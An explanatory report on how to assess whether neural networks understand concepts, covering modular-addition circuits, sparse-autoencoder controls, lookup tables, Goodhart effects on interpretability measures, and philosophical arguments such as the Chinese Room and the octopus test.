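The Pizza algorithm averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have averages on the same line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line it is, as if choosing between slices of a pizza. The resulting score is

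|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos w(a+b−c).

The second factor is the Clock score, and the first depends on how far apart the two numbers are. These are the scores for the right answer with modulus 7 and one circle:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 = 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.22 |

The numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their average is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. On circle 2 the same pair scores 0.90, so a network with several circles can still get every sum right.

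Zhong and colleagues developed two measures to distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares how the output responds to small changes in each of the two inputs. The Clock multiplies the inputs together, so its responses generally differ, while those of the Pizza are the same. Distance irrelevance is

average spread of right-answer scores among pairs with the same a − b ÷ spread over all pairs.

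It is low for the Pizza, since pairs with the same difference get similar scores.

| Measure | Clock network | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Circularity of the number representations | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Accuracy and circularity agree here, but neither shows which algorithm a network uses. The two new measures do show this, and they usually agreed across the many networks Zhong and colleagues trained. When the two conflict, Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the better sign of the Pizza and use symmetric gradients to rule out the Clock. This is sensible because it is based on what each algorithm requires, rather than on an average of the two scores.

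The study also shows how well a wrong explanation can fit. When the researchers reduced the Pizza network to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. A researcher who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the remaining variation to noise. Causal abstraction has the same problem, since several graphs can fit one network.

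We also learn little from a missing circle. By the paper's criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular representations, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Many of the others added perfectly by methods that the researchers did not fully analyse. These shares depend on the range of designs they tried, but an assessor who looked only for circles would have missed most of the networks.

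Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for one abstract method behind such circuits. The Clock and the Pizza both place numbers on circles and find the position that matches the sum. An assessor who only wants to know whether a network uses the cyclic structure of the numbers can therefore treat them alike, but would need to distinguish them to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

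A measure valid for one task may fail on a closely related one. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) tracked grokking with two measures of a network's frequencies. For modular addition, the useful measure was whether a few frequencies dominated, while for modular multiplication it was whether the waves were mostly sines or mostly cosines.

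### Measuring a network that has learned nothing

A language model with random weights can't predict text, so a measure of what a model has learned should give it a low score. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In a separate control, they kept the trained weights but gave every word a new random representation each time it appeared.

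To score a feature, the researchers had a language model read the texts that activated it and write an explanation. They then marked words in other texts, and a language model used the explanation to judge whether the marks showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, features from trained and random networks had similar scores, while features from the control scored close to chance. The scores distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

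A random network can pass this test because it still gives each word its own pattern of activity. A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to explain, even if the network has learned nothing about cats. The score may therefore be a valid measure of whether a person can name what a feature responds to, but it doesn't measure what the network has learned.

Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how many different words activated each feature. Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to one word and 2 bits for one that responds equally to four. It rose from layer to layer in trained models, as we would expect if later features were more abstract, and stayed low in random models. But it was also consistently high in the control with random word representations, so high entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract. An assessor should treat a feature as evidence of an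 abstract concept only if it has both high entropy and a good explanation.

The researchers tested only one family of models on ordinary text, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. An earlier chess study they cite found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the opposite case, where the right features are known to be present. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and varied how common each feature was. Four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while missing most of the concepts behind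 them, especially rare ones.

Autoencoders trained on real language models with some parts kept random did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The editing result is more worrying, because interventions are supposed to be harder to pass by accident. However, one version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned. That may have been enough to explain that version's performance.

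### Lookup tables and compiled transformers

A random network gives wrong answers, so it can't show whether a measure distinguishes understanding from correct answers alone. A lookup table is a better control. Chen and colleagues assume that an account of understanding should offer some insight into what, if anything, such a table lacks. For addition modulo 7, a complete table has only 49 entries and gets every sum right. A held-out test can't detect this because the table already contains every possible sum.

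A researcher can expose a lookup table by changing one of its entries. Changing the entry for 3 + 6 leaves the answers to 4 + 5 and 6 + 3 the same. In a network that uses the Clock, moving the number 3 on its circles would affect every sum that includes 3. A measure of internal dependencies should reflect this difference, and one that gives the table a high score isn't measuring those dependencies.

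Researchers can make a similar control by training a neural network on sums with randomly shuffled answers. The network can learn these answers only by memorising them, as in the random-label experiment that Freeborn recounts. This control has the same design as the network under test and can reach the same training accuracy, so differences in their scores are easier to interpret than with an untrained network.

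A compiled transformer provides a known positive case. A researcher writes an algorithm as a program, and a compiler converts it into the weights of a transformer without any training. The researcher knows what each step does and where it happens, and doesn't have to infer this from ablations. A researcher could compile the Clock, the Pizza and a lookup table into three transformers that give the same answers, then check whether a measure tells them apart.

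A measure needs to pass this check, but passing doesn't prove that it works on trained networks. A compiler usually stores each variable in its own place, which trained networks rarely do, so a measure might find a variable in the compiled network and miss it in a trained one. Researchers can make the check harder by rotating the compiled network's activations or compressing them into fewer dimensions.

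### Two networks that draw the same picture

The Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers but different scores. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose outputs are nearly identical for every possible input. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on all the pixels draws a picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the others in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures, such as a skull and a butterfly.

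The picture is all the network produces, so no behavioural test can distinguish two networks that draw the same one. But researchers can also draw the activity of each unit inside the network. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that in the trained butterfly network, these inner pictures were asymmetric and ignored the main parts of the butterfly. The Picbreeder network was much more regular. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder skull network smoothly opened the skull's mouth, while changing one in the trained version distorted the picture.

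Kumar and colleagues describe the trained networks' representations as fractured and entangled. A fractured representation uses separate pieces to handle a single regularity, such as the symmetry of two wings. In an entangled representation, features that should be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair colour might also change the trees behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

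The comparison shows that perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee good internal organisation. It gives less evidence of how common the problem is, because it covered only a few pictures and researchers judged the organisation largely by eye. People using Picbreeder also chose among variations of a picture, which favours networks whose variations make sense. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that the problem extends to large language models, and Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis is a related philosophical claim.

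Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for a measurable consequence of this difference. In one experiment, they took networks that computed y = |x| and trained them on positive x only, towards a different slope and then back again, many times. They then checked whether the networks still gave the right values for negative x. Networks they had built by hand with one shared slope forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. Picture-drawing networks showed the same pattern. The advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps, since a large change could break the shared representation.

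Forgetting is easier to score than the neatness of internal representations, but a lookup table can forget nothing and still be as fractured as a representation can be. If it has separate entries for positive and negative x, changing the positive entries and then restoring them leaves the negative ones untouched. An assessor should therefore also test the network halfway through a cycle. If the slope for positive x is now 1.2, a network with a shared slope should give 2.4 at x = −2, while the table will still give 2.

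### Training a system to score well

All these checks become less reliable if developers train a system to do well on the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure loses value once people use it as a target. Suppose that 50 of 100 networks use the right algorithm, and that 45 of these and 5 of the others pass a test. A network that passes has a 90% chance of using the algorithm. If developers train all the networks on the test until 45 of the other 50 also pass, that chance falls to 50%, the same as without the test.

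This happens because training favours anything that raises the score, and acquiring the property the measure is meant to detect is often not the easiest way to raise it. A developer who rewarded circular representations might get a circle that the network never uses. Rewarding low calibration error might produce a system that always states its average accuracy as its confidence. Feature absorption is a real example. Merging "tennis" into "tennis racket" makes an autoencoder sparser, but its features don't match concepts any better.

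Choosing among finished systems can have the same effect. A developer who trains 20 networks and releases the one with the best interchange accuracy has partly selected for a score raised by luck and by flaws in the test.

Lehman and Stanley suggest that ordinary training may already be a case of Goodhart's law, because developers optimise performance and the quality of representations may suffer. But they also found that training new networks to imitate unified representations reduced forgetting, so optimising an internal measure can improve the property it is meant to measure. Reduced forgetting was useful evidence of this because the training did not directly target it. Similarity to a unified representation would have been weak evidence by itself, because the networks were trained to imitate one. Assessors should keep at least one measure that developers have not used for training or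 selection.

### When the measures disagree

A majority vote is a poor way to settle conflicting results because several measures can fail in the same way, as accuracy and circularity did when neither distinguished the Clock from the Pizza. It is better to identify possible causes of the conflict and run a test that can tell them apart.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
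| Good behaviour, but no sign of the expected structure | The system uses another algorithm; the probe or autoencoder missed the structure; the system memorised the answers | Test withheld combinations, then compare several candidate algorithms |
| Clear structure, but poor behaviour | The algorithm is still forming; memorised answers drown it out; the structure has no use | Keep only the structure, remove the rest, and see whether behaviour improves |
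| Clear shape, but changing it has no effect | The shape comes from the statistics of the data; another component does the work | Compare the shape with one from simple word counts, then look for the component that matters |
| A swap changes the answer, but a deletion does little | Other components compensate; the swap created an unnatural state | Delete the possible backups too, and check that the swapped state is within the normal range |
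| New combinations handled well, but high reconstruction error | The system combines parts by a rule the assessor didn't try | Fit other composition functions and score them on withheld combinations |
| Same answers from two systems, but different internal measures | The systems use different algorithms, or the same one stored differently | Damage or retrain both in the same way and compare their mistakes |
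| Correct answers, but uninformative confidence | The system can't monitor itself; it makes too few mistakes to measure | Use harder questions about the same concept |
| High scores from both the trained system and a random one | The measure reflects the data or the network's design | Find a measure that separates the two before drawing any conclusion |
| High scores on familiar measures, but low scores on a new one | Developers trained or selected for the familiar measures; the new measure is invalid | Try the new measure on compiled networks and lookup tables |

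## What positive results say about real comprehension

A system that does well on all the measures uses a concept consistently, handles new combinations, relies on the right internal states and can tell which of its answers to trust. Philosophers and linguists have given three well-known arguments that such a system might still comprehend nothing. The arguments rest on different premises, only some of which the measures can test.

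### The Chinese Room

In a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. The person looks up the characters, follows the rules and passes back replies that a native speaker could have written. The argument has two premises:

1. The person can follow the rules perfectly and still not understand Chinese.
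2. A computer running a program has nothing relevant to understanding that the person lacks.

Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Behavioural tests can't count against his argument, because he assumes perfect behaviour from the start. No measure bears on his premise that the person in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, which we accept because we imagine being that person.

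Internal measures seem more relevant to the comparison between the person in Searle's Chinese room and a computer. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim argues that the story persuades us partly because it relies on a picture of AI from 1980. In that picture, someone wrote the rules in advance, and only the rules relate the symbols to each other, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to any other word. The person also can't tell a message about emotions from one about geography. Modern networks learn their own rules and arrange related concepts near each other, and some can occasionally report a concept that researchers have inserted. Kim thinks these differences weaken Searle's intuition but don't prove that the networks understand.

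This is a fair criticism of the picture, but Searle's argument barely depends on that picture. We could print a network's weights in the rulebook and have the person do the multiplication by hand. The room would then contain every feature and circuit in the network, and the person still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

The main reply to Searle, the systems reply, is that the person is only part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Freeborn's account fits this reply because the system that understands can include everything that runs automatically when someone uses it, such as the steps that turn text into numbers and back. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook, and so contain the whole system, without understanding anything. But this assumes that the person would be aware of any understanding the memorised system had. The systems reply seems better,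 and if it is right, the internal measures matter again because they describe the system that is supposed to understand.

Searle thought that the brain has a special causal power to produce thoughts that are about things, much as the stomach has the power to digest. Kim objects that this doesn't identify which property of the brain gives it that power. If the property is the ability to track how things are related, networks may have it too, and if it is conscious experience, the argument is really about consciousness.

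### Block's lookup machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme version of LOOK-UP. A conversation of limited length can go only a finite number of ways, so someone could in principle write down a sensible reply for each one. A machine that just looked up these replies would converse as well as a person, but few of us would say it understood anything. If we are right, good behaviour isn't enough for understanding.

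Block's lookup table could never be built. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, strings of 100 words. Even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ of them made sense, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The usual reply to Block is therefore that a real system that does well in long and varied conversations must be doing something other than looking up stored answers. This is a good reply about real systems, but Block only needed his machine to be possible in principle.

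The behavioural measures can't detect that Block's machine is a lookup table, because whoever wrote the table could include consistent answers, correct responses to new combinations and suitable statements of confidence. The internal measures would expose it as easily as they would any other lookup table, so good results on them largely answer Block's argument.

A real system could still have memorised some of its answers. Language models can repeat passages from their training data word for word, although Freeborn describes this as very rare compared with the rest of what they do. A network can also learn the wrong thing without memorising. Freeborn's example is a network that classifies pictures by their texture or background. It has compressed its data, but with a shortcut that may fail on other pictures.

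### Form and meaning

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It can keep up small talk. But when an islander facing a bear asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears and sticks.

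| Premise | What the measures can contribute |
|---|---|
| Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate | Nothing, since this is a claim about what meaning is |
| The system has learned only from the form of language | Nothing, but records of its training can settle this, and systems that also learn from pictures don't fit |
| Form alone is not enough to recover the relation | Probes and interventions can show how much a network has recovered from form |

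The Othello network was trained only on the names of squares, but it learned to represent the board. Kim cites similar work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that Llama-2 models represent the coordinates of places after training only on text. Form therefore contains more information about the world than the octopus story suggests.

However, a match in structure doesn't settle what a representation is about. Kim writes the condition for such a match as

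R_Z(f(wᵢ), f(wⱼ)) ≈ R_W(wᵢ, wⱼ),

where wᵢ and wⱼ are two things in the world, f gives the system's representation of each, R_W measures how the things are related and R_Z measures how similar their representations are. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle meet this condition for the months of the year, but they meet it equally well for the hours on a clock face. Nothing about the circle itself tells us which of these it represents.

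Researchers call the missing connection grounding. In *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, Roitblat (2024) discusses the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Harnad proposed connecting basic symbols to sensory experience and building other symbols from them. Roitblat doubts that this is enough. A detector can pick out apples without giving the word "apple" its meaning, and if the word meant all the apples in the world, its meaning would change with every harvest. Concepts such as truth have no characteristic appearance. Adding a camera to a language model therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

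The main reply to Bender and Koller is that the people who wrote a model's training text had already connected its words to the world. None of us has met Napoleon, but we can refer to him because we belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. Chen and colleagues describe the argument that language models can refer to him in the same way, through the people who wrote that text. The philosopher Emma Borg holds that a model's sentences can be meaningful because they belong to an existing human practice, but she suggests it may make no sense to say that the model understands them. This distinction is reasonable, since a printed book contains meaningful sentences without understanding them. The reply removes one obstacle to understanding, but whether a model understands its words also depends on what it can do with them.

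### Three tiers of understanding

All three arguments treat understanding as something a system either has or lacks. Beckmann and Queloz instead distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | What the system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature that unites different appearances of one thing | The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State-of-the-world | Links between features that match the facts, some of which it updates as things change | A link from the bridge to San Francisco, or the Othello network's board |
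| Principled | A compact mechanism that captures the rule behind many facts | The network that learned modular addition |

Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who compares the Othello network to a climate model. A researcher might work out the position of the jet streams from the model's state, even if none of its variables stands for a jet stream, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply by citing the successful linear probes and interventions, and add that the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together. This layout is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the interventions didn't test whether the network uses it, and a control with random data also produced some of it.

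They also found that shallow mechanisms work alongside deeper ones, such as the simpler rules that the Othello network seems to use late in a game. Assigning the whole network to one tier would be misleading, so an assessor should ask which mechanism produces a particular kind of answer. The lowest tier, "conceptual understanding", is also a modest standard. A model could have a feature that responds to many haikus and still misjudge plain examples, so a claim that a model has reached this tier should always come with behavioural results.

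### Fractured understanding

Freeborn gives four criteria for understanding a property of some target:

- the system contains an internal model that is adequate for the purpose;
- this model tracks the property without memorising it;
- stable connections, his bridge principles, link the model to the target;
- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

To test for memorisation, an assessor can change something that shouldn't matter, such as the lighting in a photograph of a cat, and check that the answer stays about the same. To meet the criteria for understanding, the system must also be able to derive conclusions itself. A probe that a researcher trains afterwards can provide evidence of what a network contains, but it isn't part of the system's own ability.

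Freeborn illustrates the criteria with two systems that learned from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's recorded positions and could predict positions between the recorded dates, but it had no way to work out the shape of the orbit. The other chose from a family of ellipses and found an eccentricity (a measure of how far an orbit is from a circle) of about 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. He accepts that the second system succeeded partly because its designer had built in some of Kepler's assumptions, so it is debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

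His fractured understanding hypothesis is that networks often meet the four criteria, but only in limited areas. Their internal variables don't match the natural variables of the target, and their ability comes from many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. In an example he takes from Gary Marcus, a small network was trained on even numbers to return its input. It worked for other nearby even numbers but gave nonsense for odd ones.

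The hypothesis could explain why a system can solve hard problems but fail easy ones. However, almost any mixture of successes and failures would fit it, so it needs a more precise test. An assessor could identify the separate mechanisms inside a network, predict which inputs each one handles, and check whether mistakes occur where the network switches from one mechanism to another. The hypothesis also describes only a tendency, since the network that learned modular addition eventually used one compact method for every sum.

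### Separate dimensions

Kim replaces a single score for understanding with three dimensions:

U = (S, M, P).

S, the structural dimension, is how far internal states reflect the way things in the world are related. M, the self-modelling dimension, is access to one's own internal states. P, the phenomenal dimension, is whether there is any subjective experience. People, too, can be high on one dimension and low on another. A skilled chess player may see what matters in a position at a glance (high S) without being able to explain how (low M).

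This is a useful way to sort the measures. Those of internal dependencies, composition and clusters bear on S, those of confidence and introspection bear on M, and none of them bears on P. Kim describes current models as having substantial S and limited M, and leaves open whether they have P.

Kim's account of the Chinese Room is less convincing. Kim gives the room a high P because the person inside is conscious, gives it S and M values near zero, and concludes that experience alone isn't enough for understanding. But Kim bases P on the person and S on the rulebook. The person is conscious but lacks the relevant experience, that of understanding Chinese. A rulebook that could sustain any conversation would probably also need a great deal of structure.

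Kim doesn't decide whether S and M would be enough without P. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that comprehension consists of many accumulated abilities and nothing else, which suggests that S and M could be enough.

### Criteria as tests to pass

Roitblat thinks a machine could understand without a biological brain or consciousness. He proposes criteria, such as representing causes and judging which members of a category are typical. But he warns against treating them as tests to pass, because a system might meet all of them without understanding.

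He compares this with electrical resistance. If resistance is just the ratio of voltage to current,

R = V ÷ I,

we can't explain a drop in voltage by pointing to the resistance, because we have defined one in terms of the other. The explanation has to come from something else, such as electrons colliding with atoms. In the same way, if understanding just means passing the measures, it is empty to say that a system passed because it understands.

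Roitblat also points out that success can have other causes, so passing a test doesn't prove that a system understands a concept. A pass can still be evidence. Suppose 90% of systems that understand a concept pass a test, and 30% of those that don't understand it also pass. A pass then triples the odds that a system understands, raising a 50% chance to 75%. To make a pass stronger evidence, an assessor has to rule out the other explanations. Comparisons with random networks and memorising networks are meant to do this.

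His case against language models is weaker. He argues that they represent only statistical relations between words because people designed and trained them that way. Beckmann and Queloz reply that we can infer little about how a network performs its training task from the task itself. The Othello network supports their reply.

### History and experience

Under each of these four positions, the kinds of understanding that machines have or could have do not require experience. Some other accounts do require it, and some require a suitable causal history.

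Chen and colleagues illustrate the requirement of history with a system that labels a picture "class 949". We can find out what the system has recognised by looking at the pictures that people put in that class, which are of strawberries. In another example, an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex. Learning about a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If we think the therapist understands only the Alex it met, then its history must determine which Alex it understands.

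Two networks with identical weights would get identical scores on every measure, even if one had learned from strawberries and the other had got its weights by coincidence. The measures therefore can't show how a network got its weights, but records of the training data often can. Training also matters if a state represents something because selection gave it that function, as some accounts hold. Beckmann and Queloz describe the view that training is a kind of selection, so that if a feature's function is to represent one bridge, its response to another bridge is an error.

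History seems a reasonable way to decide what a representation is about, as with the circle that could stand for months or hours, but it seems less relevant to how well a system understands. LOOK-UP's entries can come straight from measurements, so it may have a more direct link to real falling objects than EQUATION does, but it still can't answer a question about the Moon.

The case for requiring experience for understanding is strongest for concepts like love. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The daughter knows how to use the word, but she lacks the experience. It is hard to see what experience would add to an understanding of modular addition.

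None of the measures in this report tests for experience. They record what a system outputs, what states it has, and what happens when someone changes those states. A person who believes that the system has experiences and a person who doesn't can expect the same results. Introspection experiments test whether a report depends on an internal state, not whether being in that state feels like anything. A model's statement that it has feelings is weak evidence, because the model learned from people who write about theirs. Kim argues that a denial is even weaker evidence, since only a conscious system could validly judge whether it is conscious. There is no accepted way to measure experience.

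The requirement that understanding include experience is also open to doubt. People often feel that they understand something when they don't. Chen and colleagues also suggest that experience might be necessary for acquiring the right internal model of something like love, without being part of understanding it. If so, a system without experience would lack that model, and the measures could in principle detect this.

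### Whether understanding has to look human

Llama adds months as if they were ordinary numbers, and the Othello network tracks "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Both methods work, though a person might use neither. Freeborn avoids criteria based on human psychology, and Roitblat thinks intelligent machines would have to solve most of the problems people solve, but wouldn't have to solve them in the same way. This seems right for arithmetic, where the correct answers don't depend on how anyone reaches them. Beckmann and Queloz see using many different mechanisms in parallel as a difference from human thinking, but people mix mechanisms too. Most of us remember that 6 × 7 is 42 and could also work it out by adding.

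Comparing machines with people can also set an unfair standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an idealised picture of human performance. He recommends learning from psychologists who compare species and try to design tests that are fair to each.

Resemblance to people matters when the concept being tested is part of a human practice. A system that sorted jokes by length might be consistent, but it wouldn't have our concept of a joke. Resemblance also affects how much testing a system needs, because short exams work only when misunderstandings are predictable, as people's are. A system that works differently may still understand the concept, but its mistakes would be harder to predict, so an assessor would need many more questions to find out.

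### Three claims about aunts

The evidence an assessor needs depends on the claim. One example is the claim that one language model with fixed parameters understands the concept of an aunt (a parent's sister).

The weakest claim, that the model reliably applies the concept to descriptions of families, needs only behavioural evidence. The model should define "aunt", pick out aunts, make up families that contain one and correct families that don't, all in varied wordings and with invented names. It should handle new combinations, such as the aunt of someone's aunt, as well as it handles the separate parts. The assessor should repeat the questions and also give them to people. This claim could be true of Block's machine, so anyone who thinks the machine understands nothing will want more evidence of understanding.

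A stronger claim is that the model represents how parents, sisters and aunts are related, and uses this to answer. Suppose the model is given a text in which Leo's mother is Ana, Ana's sister is Rosa, and Eva's sister is Nina. If a researcher changes the model's representation of Leo's mother from Ana to Eva, its answer to "Who is Leo's aunt?" should change from Rosa to Nina, but its answer to "Who is Rosa's sister?" should remain Ana. The assessor should compare this explanation with simpler ones, such as that the model names the last woman mentioned. The same intervention should work on unfamiliar kinds of question, and deleting the representation should damage the model's answers more than deleting others of the same size. The assessor should also report how many of the model's answers depend on this representation, because shallower mechanisms may produce the rest.

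The strongest claim is that the model comprehends what an aunt is in the full sense that a person does. To support it, the assessor needs all of this evidence and whatever else the chosen account of comprehension requires. If the account requires a suitable history, that includes records showing that the model learned the word from people who used it for real aunts. If the account requires experience, nobody knows what evidence would be enough, and the assessor should leave the claim undecided however well the model does on everything else.
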